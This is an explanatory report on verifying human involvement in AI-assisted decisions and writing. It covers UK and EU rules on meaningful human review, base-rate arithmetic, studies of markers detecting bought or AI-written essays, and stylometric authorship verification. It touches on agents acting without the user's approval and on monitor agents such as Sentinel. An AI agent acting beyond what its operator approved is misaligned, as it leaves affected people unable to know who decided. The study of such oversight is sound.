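# Verifying that a human took part: telling AI-assisted people from autonomous agents

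## What the rules require and what a check would have to show

Under some laws, the legal outcome depends on whether a person took a real part in something a computer produced or did. Without that involvement, a loan decision may be unlawful and a picture may have no copyright. These laws rely on somebody being able to find out whether a person took part. That is getting harder because consumers can now use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a person, often through that person's own accounts.

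Suppose an applicant for a flat gets an email from the landlord's account saying she has chosen someone else. She may have read the applications, decided, and asked an AI system to word the refusal politely. An AI agent may have ranked the applicants and drafted the refusal, and she may have gone through both before sending it. She may have tapped "approve" without opening any of the applications. Or she may have told the agent a month ago to fill the flat, and never have heard of this applicant. In all four cases, the applicant gets the same email, from the same address and signed with the same name.

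Products on the market in late 2026 make all of these plausible. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users give a dot goals and define what it may do on its own, and a separate check runs before it acts. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which announced wider availability on 2 December, a dot finds that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, looks up the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request "once you approve". OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of its launch announcement, describes a looser arrangement in which the dot delivers work before the user has thought to ask for it, as if the user had finished it personally.

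Meta's agent, Muse, plans a job such as sending an email or finding a deal, and goes ahead once the user authorises it. A second agent, Sentinel, is meant to stop Muse from doing things the user has not approved, according to Schenck (2026), in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*. Purchases are controlled more tightly. Meta says the user must approve each one, even after linking a shop account or storing card details (GeekRadar, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*, 2026). If this control works, somebody taps a button at every checkout, but nobody has to be present while Muse compares products, because it keeps working after the user closes the app. Unless Meta tells the shop more, the shop sees only an order from a known customer.

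The landlord who decides for herself, or who reads the ranking and the draft before sending, is an *AI-assisted human* because she uses AI but directs or judges this particular email. If she has never heard of the applicant, the email is the work of an *autonomous agent*, an AI system that chose and carried out the action without a person directing or approving it. She is still the agent's *operator*, the person who set it up and runs it. If she approves the email without reading it, neither "AI-assisted human" nor "autonomous agent" fits well, because she approved the email but didn't judge it.

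A check on the landlord's email might show that a person was there (*presence*), what that person supplied (*contribution*), or whether that person weighed the matter and could have changed the result (*judgement*). A fingerprint that unlocks the phone at the moment of approval is decent evidence of presence but not of the other two. Judgement can exist without any visible contribution. If the landlord studies the ranking for an hour, agrees with it and sends the draft unchanged, she has exercised judgement, but a method that looks for human wording would not detect it because she wrote none of the email.

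### Decisions about people

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. Britain kept the text when it left the EU, as the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still insist on human intervention and contest the decision.

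The difficulty is the word "solely". Read literally, it takes a decision outside the Article if one clerk presses one key. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has at times come close to this reading. Its *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, which quotes the old Article 22, says "there must be no human involvement in the decision-making process". But by 2019 the ICO had moved away from the literal reading. The legal blog Data Protection Report (2019) summarised the ICO's view that where reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs, the law may treat their decisions as solely automated. This could include reviewers who assessed the outputs carefully but kept no evidence of it.

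Parliament then replaced Article 22 with Article 22A through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025). Under the new article, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful", but people applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour). A minister can also declare by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement and what doesn't. The matching provisions for law enforcement, now in the *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018), took full effect on 5 February 2026.

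The most detailed attempt to fill the gap is the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The ICO says that for involvement to be meaningful, a human should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, and should have both the ability to influence that outcome and the authority to alter it. The reviewer needs enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and must take into account the data behind the decision. These requirements apply to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The organisation should also keep a record of how the human was involved. The ICO issued this guidance as a consultation draft on 31 March 2026, and its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform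 a statutory code of practice.

The rule therefore requires a human to exercise judgement before the decision takes effect, and how much else the human contributes hardly matters. In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO still counts this as a human decision, although the machine supplied all the evidence. The landlord who studied her agent's ranking would be in the same position as the manager, but the landlord who tapped "approve" would not, assuming that losing the flat was serious enough for the applicant (the ICO lists access to housing among the things to consider).

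An organisation also has a motive to overstate human involvement. If a significant decision counts as solely automated, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These duties don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved. This makes it tempting to add a person for form's sake, and some organisations seem to do little more. Mondaq reported that the ICO found employers relying on recruitment tools without effective human oversight, and in 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled against Uber over the limited human role in dismissing drivers.

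### Oversight of high-risk systems

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act has a similar aim but applies to the design of "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The company that makes such a system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay alert to the tendency to over-trust it, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

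Compliance with Article 14 shows that someone *could* have exercised judgement over a particular decision, but not that anyone did, since an overseer may have excellent controls and never use them. For the remote identification of people from their faces or other bodily features, however, the Act generally forbids acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, so a check would have to show that both confirmations actually took place in the individual case.

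None of this is binding yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review explained. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028.

### Labels on AI-written text

The AI Act's labelling rule, by contrast, has applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm. Under Article 50(4), anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or manipulate text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that AI generated or manipulated it. The duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation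 also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission (2026) defines human review in those guidelines as "the deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Checking the facts is the minimum. Correcting spelling and grammar, having an editorial policy on file, or approving content quickly without real engagement does not qualify. For example, the Commission rejects the case of an article that a second AI system reviews and edits before a human gives it a superficial grammar check. It accepts the case of an AI-generated public safety warning that an official approves before it goes out. The two examples are a little hard to reconcile, because the second does not say what the official did before approving the warning. Presumably the official read and checked it, but an outsider who had only the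 approval could not tell.

If an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies and the text needs a label. A check therefore has to show that a competent person examined the substance of the current version, not just that an editor was at work that day.

Reed Smith noted that publishers can demonstrate compliance by following a Code of Practice, which the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have assessed as adequate. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, an early draft of the Code would have required publishers relying on the exemption to keep logs identifying the reviewer and the date of approval. Such a log identifies who is responsible for the text and is some evidence that a person was present, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer examined anything.

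The landlord's email falls outside this rule altogether, because the Commission does not count private correspondence as published text.

### Copyright

Copyright depends on what a person contributed to the work. American law requires a human author, and in 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal to register a picture whose owner, Stephen Thaler, had named his machine as its only author. Most disputes are less clear-cut, because a person contributed something and the question is whether it was enough. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office took the position that prompts alone, with the tools then available, do not give users enough control to make them authors of the output. People can still hold copyright in text they wrote themselves, in their selection and arrangement of machine-made material, and in their own creative changes to it. EU law reaches a similar result by requiring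 that a work reflect its author's free and creative choices.

A 2023 refusal shows how much this differs from the data protection test. Jason Allen told the Copyright Office that he had entered at least 624 prompts to get one image from the generator Midjourney. He must have looked at many candidates and rejected nearly all of them, which would ordinarily count as judgement. The Office refused to register the image because he would not disclaim the parts the machine had made. Copyright depends on who supplied the expression. The finished work is often poor evidence of that, and some courts have begun to ask claimants for proof of how they made it.

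One person can therefore pass under one rule and fail under another on the same facts, so whether a human was involved depends on which rule is applied. An editor who checks every claim in an AI-written article and changes nothing qualifies for the exemption from labelling but is not an author of the text. A columnist who writes every word of a piece, approves it and then lets an AI system substantially rework it before publication is the author of the original, but the published version still needs a label.

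### Why involvement is a matter of degree

Even within one kind of involvement, there is no natural line between some and none. One landlord may read every application and another may read nothing, but a third may skim the top three, and a fourth may open the ranking, see a name she likes and stop there. The law has to set a threshold somewhere, and British law has more than one. For the intelligence services, the 2025 Act treats a decision as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An approve button that people press without thinking would arguably provide that opportunity, but it would fall well short of what Article 22A requires on the ICO's reading.

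The rules also differ on when the human must take part. The ICO says a human must step in before the organisation applies the decision to anyone. In some circumstances, such as protecting national security, police and other law enforcement bodies can leave out the usual safeguards for an automated decision if they reconsider it as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A check therefore has to show both that a human gave the decision real thought and when they did so.

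The hardest distinction to draw is between taking part in a system and taking part in a decision. Somebody designed the landlord's agent, and the landlord set it up and gave it a goal. The ICO does not count designing or building a system as meaningful involvement, because it happens long before any decision and cannot influence a specific outcome. Nor does it count entering the data for the system to process.

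But the ICO also accepts that a person can decide some things in advance. When a business chooses which payment cards to take and a machine accepts or rejects cards accordingly, the ICO says the human made the decision and the machine only applied it. The difference is whether the machine has anything left to evaluate. If the landlord tells her agent to turn down anyone who cannot move in before March, each refusal on that ground is her decision, even if she is asleep when the agent sends it. If she tells it to pick someone reliable, the agent has to assess each applicant, and the assessment is not hers. Real instructions, such as "reliable, and in by March", often combine a rule with a request for an opinion.

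To show that an agent's operator took part in a particular refusal, a check needs evidence about that refusal, or about an instruction so specific that it left the agent nothing to decide. Proof of who operates the agent, such as a subscription, a set-up log or a list of standing instructions, does not show that the operator took part in a given act, though it may matter a great deal for deciding who pays when something goes wrong.

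### What a flag is worth

Any check will make mistakes, and people often miscalculate how much they matter. Suppose staff were meant to review 1,000 reports, but no human took part in 50 of them. The *base rate*, meaning the share of all items checked that have the feature being looked for, is 5%. An organisation's check catches 80% of those 50 reports, which is its *hit rate*, also called sensitivity by statisticians. It wrongly flags 4% of the other 950, which is its *false alarm rate*.

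| | No human part | Human took part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 912 | 922 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The check flags 78 reports, and 38 of them are innocent. A manager who treats a flag as proof will be wrong about half the time, with a check whose error rate on innocent reports is only 4%. The reason is that there are 19 times as many innocent reports as guilty ones, so a small share of them is still a lot of reports. With *h* for the hit rate, *f* for the false alarm rate and *b* for the base rate, the share of flags that are correct is

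*hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

which here is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.038), or 51%.

The result of that formula depends heavily on the base rate, which is usually unknown. If only 5 reports in 1,000 had no human part, the same check would flag 4 of them along with about 40 innocent ones, so roughly one flag in eleven would be right. If half the reports had no human part, 95% of flags would be right. A university or regulator therefore cannot judge how far to trust a flag from a vendor's accuracy figures alone. It also needs an estimate of how common the problem is among the people or documents it checks.

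If the 78 flagged reports go through a second check with the same two rates, about 32 of the 40 true cases and 1 or 2 of the 38 innocent ones will be flagged again, so around 95% of the remaining flags will be correct. However, 18 of the original 50 true cases will now be missed. The calculation assumes that the two checks err independently. If both react to the same feature, such as a formal prose style, innocent people who are flagged by the first will tend to be flagged by the second, and the second flag adds little evidence.

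Measuring a hit rate requires a set of cases where the truth is already known, and what counts as the truth depends on where the law sets its threshold. Suppose that the check on the 1,000 reports looks for traces of a person's approval, and that in 200 of the 950 reports with a human part, the person approved without reading. Under the Commission's definition of human review, those 200 count as unreviewed, like the 50 with no human part. The check cannot tell an unread approval from a careful one, so it flags only 4% of the 200, which is 8. Added to the 40 it already caught, that makes 48 out of 250. Its hit rate falls from 80% to 19%, though the software and the reports are the same.

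## Experienced readers judging the finished work

The simplest check is to ask someone who knows the subject whether the work looks right. This costs little and needs no cooperation from the author. Much of the evidence on how well it works comes from universities and concerns *contract cheating*, where a student hands in work that somebody else produced for payment or as a favour. A student who buys an essay is in much the same position as a person who leaves a job to an AI agent, because each puts their name on work but did not decide what it says. Bought essays also suit experiments, because researchers can order the essays and so know which ones are fake.

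### Bought essays among real ones

Dawson and Sutherland-Smith (2018), in *Can markers detect contract cheating?*, tested whether markers can spot bought assignments, which websites that sell essays often promise nobody can detect. At Deakin University in Australia, they paid seven experienced markers to read the same 20 second-year psychology assignments, six of which the researchers had bought, and to flag any that looked bought. The markers caught 62% of the bought assignments and wrongly flagged 4% of the real ones.

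That is about 26 correct flags out of a possible 42, and 4 mistakes in 98 decisions about real work, so both rates are rough. The 95% confidence intervals are 46% to 76% for the hit rate and 1% to 11% for the false alarm rate. Times Higher Education's *‘Undetectable’ ghostwriters rumbled by markers* (2017) reported that some markers caught every bought assignment, and that for some the error on real work was as high as 11%. The 11% looks like the top of the confidence interval. It can't be an individual marker's error rate, because each marker read only 14 real assignments, so one mistake would be 7% and two would be 14%.

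*Buyer beware* (Deakin University, 2017) reports that markers most often flagged an assignment because it did not answer the questions, had structural problems, ignored the instructions, lacked key sections or made too little use of psychological theory. *How to detect contract cheating* (Sutherland-Smith, Dawson and Dullaghan, 2018), a briefing for teaching staff, adds that tables, figures and personal reflections were the parts most often missing. When one task asked for psychological theory about development, the essay sites supplied medical theory instead. They also tended to leave out the unit's main theorists.

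Most of these faults also appear in the work of weak students, which may explain some of the false alarms. A student who skipped the lectures, for example, will also leave out the theorists. Theory from the wrong field is perhaps a better clue, but only a marker who knows what the unit taught is likely to notice it.

*Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (2018) was a larger study by the same researchers, with 15 markers from psychology, nutrition, marketing and genetics. Each marker judged 20 assignments from their own unit, six of them bought, as before. They then attended a three-hour workshop and judged 20 new assignments. In the workshop, markers from the same unit debated four assignments that had caused the most mistakes in the first round. After each debate, they learned whether the assignment was bought and noted what they should have looked for.

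Before the workshop, the markers caught 58% of the bought work and wrongly flagged 17% of the real work. Afterwards, they caught 82% and wrongly flagged 13%. The rise in detection was statistically significant, but the small fall in false alarms could easily be due to chance. The pilot's false-alarm rate of 4% now looks optimistic, since the untrained markers in the larger study had a significantly higher rate.

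It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the workshop, because every marker attended it and there was no comparison group. The first round of judging may have helped simply as practice, and the second batch may have been easier. Results also varied a lot by subject. In marketing, the hit rate rose from 33% to 100%, but this reflects only two markers, who together went from 4 correct decisions out of 12 to all 12. The researchers also had to assume that the assignments students gave them were the students' own work.

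### Readers who missed the bought work

Lines (2016), in *Ghostwriters guaranteeing grades?*, got a very different result when markers had no reason to be suspicious. She ordered one undergraduate and one master's history essay from each of 13 websites. Three academics graded all 26, believing that students had written them. On their average grades, 11 of the 13 undergraduate essays and 7 of the 13 master's essays passed, as Lines recounts in Capstone Editing's *Universities Fail to Deal with the Newest Form of Plagiarism*. One essay at each level earned a high distinction, according to Times Higher Education's *Essay mills turning out high-quality essays undetected* (2016).

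The essays contained plenty of clues. Lines counted 24 out of 26 with referencing errors and only nine that followed her instructions. Some had title pages with the student's details left blank, or file properties that named a different author. Lines suspects that a professor with 200 papers to grade in three days would attribute these to carelessness, which seems reasonable.

For *We tried buying a college admissions essay online, here's what happened* (2019), the American television programme Good Morning America bought an admissions essay for less than $50. It asked four former admissions officers to find the fake among five essays, the other four of which were by students who had won college places. None of the officers identified it. One of them, Sally Ganga, thought the bought essay was probably the worst of the five and for that reason "couldn't be the fake one". The Deakin markers,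 by contrast, had treated poor work as a sign of a purchase.

CRADLE's *Don't believe Good Morning America*, a reply from Deakin's research centre for assessment, pointed out that the television test used 20 judgements, while the two Deakin studies used 740. If each officer had picked an essay at random, all four would have missed the bought one 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The result is therefore compatible with guessing, but it can't rule out modest skill.

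The officers also had less information than the markers. A typical marker in the larger Deakin study had marked the same unit for several semesters and knew what the assignment asked for. An admissions essay has no set reading that a fake might leave out, and the panel did not see the rest of the application. One panellist, Davin Sweeney, said a fake would normally stand out because it would not match the applicant's other details.

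The warning probably explains most of the gap between Deakin and Lines. Lines's academics had no warning and were judging quality, and most of the essays were good enough to pass. Her bundle also contained no genuine essays, so the academics could not compare the bought ones with real student work, and the experiment could not measure a false alarm rate. In another British study, ten unwarned markers likewise read two bought assignments without suspecting either. These studies also differed in other ways, but *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) describes an experiment with only 21 women that did vary the warning. Those who knew that their chat partner might be an AI identified it correctly 85% of the time, against 52% for those who did not know.

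### A class where 3% of essays are bought

In both Deakin studies 30% of the assignments were bought, which makes it easier to measure a hit rate but is presumably far above the share in a real class. In surveys since 2014, around 15.7% of students admitted to buying work. The share of essays that are bought is probably lower, since a student who bought one may have written all the others.

Suppose a large class hands in 1,000 essays and 30 of them, or 3%, are bought. At the pilot's rates the markers would catch about 19 of the 30 and wrongly flag about 39 of the 970 honest essays. Only about a third of the flags would be right. The rates from the larger study give worse results:

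| Rates used | Bought essays caught (of 30) | Honest essays flagged (of 970) | Flags that are right | Flags that are right when 30% are bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 19 | 39 | 32% | 87% |
| Larger study, before workshop | 17 | 165 | 10% | 59% |
| Larger study, after workshop | 25 | 126 | 16% | 73% |

The trained markers catch the most bought essays, but their flags are half as likely to be right as those from the pilot's markers, because they wrongly flag about three times as many honest essays. The share of the pilot's flags that are right is also uncertain. It would be about two thirds if the pilot's true false alarm rate were 1%, the bottom of its confidence interval, and about one in seven if the rate were 11%, the top.

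A university could accept these numbers if a flag led only to a conversation with the student, but it could not fairly use them to decide guilt. The Deakin researchers do not suggest that it should. They note that their markers had to make a judgement without having to build a case, and that proving a case can be almost impossible even when the marker is sure.

### Does the skill carry over to AI text?

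The best-known test took place at the University of Reading in England in the summer of 2023. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, used invented student accounts to submit 63 take-home exam scripts written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. These made up about 5% of all scripts across five psychology modules, and the markers did not know about the experiment.

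The markers flagged 4 of the 63 scripts, leaving 94% undetected, and mentioned AI in only two cases. They had some warning, because ChatGPT was constantly in the news and the school had told them to watch for answers that seemed too good to be true, covered material outside the module or cited references that did not support the claims. The researchers also made no attempt to disguise GPT-4's answers and submitted them almost unchanged.

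This study is now dated, since GPT-4 is several generations old. It resembles Lines's experiment more than the Deakin ones, because it measured what markers notice during ordinary marking. It has no false alarm rate either, because the 1,134 real scripts came from students who could have used AI at home, and nobody knows how many of those scripts were entirely human.

The grades may matter more than the detection rate. At Reading, the AI scripts scored on average about half a degree class higher than the students' scripts. The AI did worse than the students only in a final-year module, which received just three AI scripts. Many of the clues at Deakin were faults, such as a missing section or an unanswered question. A marker who relies on faults will have few clues when the AI's answer is better than most of the class's.

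Later studies told readers what to look for, but most readers still did badly. Ramos reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, most of them on text, and found that accuracy was generally close to chance. In a set of academic extracts, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. Trainee teachers judging school essays were right 49.9% of the time, and members of a medical school's admissions committee were right 56% of the time. Knowing the subject or the type of document evidently helps much less with AI text than it helped the Deakin markers with bought essays.

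The review may slightly understate readers' accuracy. Only 2 of its 24 results on text were clearly above chance, but Ramos calculated the uncertainty from the number of readers, not the number of texts they judged. Two readers of applications to a physical therapy programme spotted AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but by this method a result from two people can never be clearly above chance, even if both have perfect scores.

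Studies outside the review fit the same pattern. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people rated news texts, and their ratings of human and machine writing were almost identical. Text from small models that anyone can download fooled them just as effectively as text from the much larger GPT-4o. The 28 medical educators in *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?* did a little better, correctly identifying the author of 2.7 out of 4 reflections on average, where guessing would give 2.

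### People who use AI to write

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found that the readers in their study who often used AI for writing were much better at recognizing AI text. They asked people to sort non-fiction articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by AI models given the same headlines. Four readers who never used AI, or used it only for things other than writing, caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to chance. Five readers who often used AI for writing and editing caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 3%. Over five rounds and 300 articles, the majority verdict of these five was wrong once. They did better than most automated detectors.

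The five experienced readers had learned which words the models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and recognised formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The other readers suspected any fancy word or neutral tone. They also took correct grammar as a sign of a human author, although the humans made more mistakes.

The study shows that such readers exist but not how common they are, because it found only five, and the researchers had recruited four of them for their similarity to an early participant who did very well. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, found no link between accuracy and how often people used AI. Their 254 Czech speakers were shown pairs of short extracts, one by a human and one by GPT-4o, and asked to pick the human one. The two findings may be compatible. The Czech researchers asked how often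 people used AI for any purpose, and some of the poor readers in the American study also used it, but not for writing. The Czech extracts were also only about 100 words long, which leaves less room for writing habits to show.

Being told after each pair whether they had been right did help the Czech readers. Those who got this feedback were correct 65.1% of the time, against 55.4% for the rest. This gives some support to the Deakin workshop, which worked in a similar way. Without feedback, people did worst when they were most confident, falling below chance. A marker who has never had an accusation confirmed or refuted is in the same position, and may be very confident in a bad rule.

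Even a good reader's skill can fail when the models change. One of Russell's five experts caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds. When the researchers switched to o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model, that reader caught 17%, and when they instructed the model to sound more human, the reader caught none. The reader had relied too heavily on informal language as a sign of a human author. The group's verdict stayed accurate because the other four used different clues.

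All of those models are now old. In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) used models from 2026 to write new abstracts for 15 published urology studies, and mixed them with the originals. Eight urologists recognised 49.3% of the AI abstracts and mistook 37.6% of the human ones for AI. They judged abstracts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 to be human 60% of the time, almost as often as the originals (62.4%). Confident answers were no more accurate than hesitant ones.

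The urologists also agreed with each other no more than they would have by chance. A vote among them would have achieved little, because voting helps only when individual readers do better than guessing. The test was hard, since short scientific abstracts sound much alike, and the urologists were not chosen for experience writing with AI. It is not known whether readers like Russell's five could still recognize AI writing from the models of late 2026.

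### What a reader's suspicion is evidence of

Nearly all these experiments gave readers texts written either wholly by a person or wholly by a machine. The rules on oversight, labelling and copyright mostly concern cases in between. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, tested those cases with introductions from 30 articles on medical simulation training. They prepared five versions of each: the original, a lightly AI-edited version, a heavily AI-edited version, a text GPT-4o wrote from a list of the authors' points, and a text it wrote from the title alone.

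Five researchers from the same field tried to identify which version they were reading. They were right 19% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. They judged 13 of the 30 untouched human texts to be entirely AI-generated, but only 3 of the 30 texts that were. The sample is small, but it shows no sign that readers can tell a person who had their spelling corrected from one who supplied only a title.

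Differences in how people work with AI may leave some trace in the finished text. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot, after warning about half of them that a detector would scan the result. Other people compared pairs of these pieces and chose the one "written by a human", without knowing that both writers had used AI. They chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time. With only 21 pieces, a few distinctive ones could account for that result, and 54% is too close to chance to be useful for judging an individual author.

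Experienced readers can notice when a piece of work does not fit its setting. It may use theory the course never taught, or sound nothing like the person who handed it in (though anonymous marking, common at universities, removes the second clue). Either is a reason to ask what the person contributed. But a mismatch with the course may only mean that an honest student misread the assignment, and a dishonest student can avoid it by giving an AI system the lecture notes along with the question. GPT-4 at Reading had only the question and a word count, so clues that depend on course content will probably get weaker as students give AI systems more material.

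A person's judgement may not show in the finished work. For example, the landlord studied the ranking for an hour and then sent her agent's draft unchanged.

The applicant for the landlord's flat has less to go on than any of these readers. She has a few polite sentences, no assignment to compare them with, and perhaps no earlier email from the landlord. If the refusal mentions a dog she does not own, she can tell that something went wrong, but either an agent or a landlord who mixed up two applications could have made that mistake.

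## Comparing the work with the person's earlier writing

If the applicant for the flat had earlier emails from the landlord, she could check whether the refusal was written in the same style. *Authorship verification* makes this comparison by measuring features of the writing to estimate whether two texts have the same author. It is one use of stylometry, the statistical study of style.

The method relies on habits that people barely notice in themselves or others. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) describe the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie on a trip around the world and emailed her family in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists could still tell the two apart because he used them for a different grammatical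 function than she did.

### From two texts to a score

The examiner first collects texts that the person certainly wrote, ideally recent ones of the same kind as the disputed text. A program then turns each text into a list of counts, for example of punctuation marks or of function words such as "the", "but" and "of", which people use whatever the topic. Many programs instead count short runs of characters. A run of four such as "ing," (with the comma) captures both a word ending and a punctuation habit. Before counting, some methods replace nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with labels for the type of word, so that two texts don't look alike just because they share a topic.

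The next step is to measure how close two lists are. Suppose that, per 1,000 words, a student's old essays contain 6 uses of "but", 2 of "which" and 1 semicolon, and that a new essay contains 5, 3 and 1. A common measure, cosine similarity, multiplies the matching counts, adds up the products and divides by the size of the two lists:

(6×5 + 2×3 + 1×1) / (√(6² + 2² + 1²) × √(5² + 3² + 1²)) = 37 / 37.9 = 0.98

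The result is 1 if the counts have the same proportions and 0 if the lists have nothing in common. Real programs use hundreds or thousands of features.

A similarity of 0.98 is weak evidence on its own, because most English essays use common words at similar rates. The program therefore needs to compare the new essay with other people's writing too. If a classmate's essays have counts of 2, 6 and 3, their similarity to the new essay is only 0.75, which is some evidence that the student wrote it. One established method makes many such comparisons, each with a random selection of features and of writers who resemble the student, and records where the student's earlier work ranks each time. If the student's work nearly always ranks first, the student probably wrote the new essay.

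Finally, the program needs a cut-off score. Some programs have two, and return "same author" above the upper one, "different author" below the lower one, and no answer in between. Researchers set these cut-offs using pairs of texts whose authors they know. Many newer systems replace the hand-picked features with a neural network trained on many writers' work to place texts by the same author close together. These systems are often more accurate, but it is hard to explain to an accused student which writing habits the result depends on.

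### Turning a score into odds

Forensic scientists like to express such a score as a *likelihood ratio*:

LR = P(evidence | same author) / P(evidence | different author)

The top is the probability of getting this score if the person wrote the text, and the bottom is the probability of getting it if somebody else did. To find out how likely it is that the person wrote the text, one also needs the odds before the comparison:

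posterior odds = prior odds × LR

In the class where 3% of essays are bought, the odds that a given student wrote the essay are 97 to 3, or about 32 to 1, before any comparison. Suppose the new essay is so unlike the student's old work that only 2% of same-author pairs score this low, against 40% of different-author pairs. The likelihood ratio is 0.02 / 0.40 = 0.05, so the evidence favours a different author by 20 to 1. The posterior odds are 32.3 × 0.05, or about 1.6 to 1, so there is still a 62% chance that the student wrote the essay.

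If a marker already had separate reasons to think there was a 50% chance that the student bought the essay, the prior odds would be 1 to 1. The same score would then leave only a 5% chance that the student wrote it.

The denominator of the ratio depends on who or what else might have written the work. A program calibrated on other students' essays can help decide whether this student or another one wrote it. If the realistic alternative is an AI system, the calibration should use AI-written essays, preferably on the same assignment.

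### The PAN competitions

The best public tests come from PAN, a workshop series on text forensics that began in 2007. Research teams submit software, and the organisers run it on new texts. *Overview of PAN 2021* (Bevendorff, Chulvi and colleagues, 2021) describes that year's verification task, which used fan fiction, amateur stories set in the worlds of existing books and films. Teams could train their programs on 276,000 pairs of stories. The test pairs came from authors who were not in the training data, and the two stories in each pair belonged to different fictional worlds.

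For each pair, a program had to give the probability that one person wrote both texts, or exactly 0.5 to abstain. The final score was the average of five measures. One, AUROC, is the chance that a random same-author pair gets a higher score than a random different-author pair, so guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Another was accuracy with some credit for abstaining. Two focused on how well the program found same-author pairs, and the fifth measured how close its probabilities were to the correct answers.

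Boenninghoff, Nickel and Kolossa won with a score of 0.955. Their system, described in *O2D2* (2021), has a component that looks for pairs the system cannot reliably decide and leaves them unanswered. Several other teams scored above 0.9, and verification began to look almost solved.

The next two competitions used a harder collection of texts by about 100 young English speakers, and the two texts in a pair were always of different kinds. Stamatatos, Kestemont and colleagues (2022), in *Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2022*, drew the pairs from essays, emails, text messages and business memos. Stamatatos, Kredens and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2023*, used essays, emails, and transcripts of interviews and other speech.

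| Year | Texts in each pair | Test pairs | Best overall score | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Two fan-fiction stories | 19,999 | 0.955 | 0.987 |
| 2022 | Two different kinds of written text | 10,478 | 0.600 | 0.598 |
| 2023 | Two different kinds, written or spoken | 9,656 | 0.623 | 0.616 |

The later scores are even worse than they look, because a program could score about 0.59 by giving every pair the same probability, barely above 50%, of having a single author. Half the pairs in those tests did have a single author. The best overall score in 2022 went to a simple program the organisers had supplied for comparison, which used cosine similarity to compare counts of four-character sequences. It answered "same author" 9,199 times and "different author" 17 times. The 2023 winner did very well on pairs of essays and emails, but it had trained on a collection that included those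 test pairs. On the other combinations of text types, it scored between 0.54 and 0.62.

The organisers also ran the three best programs from 2021 on the 2022 texts, without adapting them. The programs' scores fell from above 0.93 to between 0.31 and 0.36. The 2021 winner answered "different author" for 10,370 of the 10,478 pairs, so it must have given that answer for at least 98% of the pairs that one person had written. It could decline to answer, but did so only 98 times. If a university had used it to compare students' essays with their emails, it would have attributed nearly every essay to someone other than the student.

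*Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) describes PAN's task on detecting AI text, which began in 2024, as the successor to the verification series.

### Short texts, other genres and old texts

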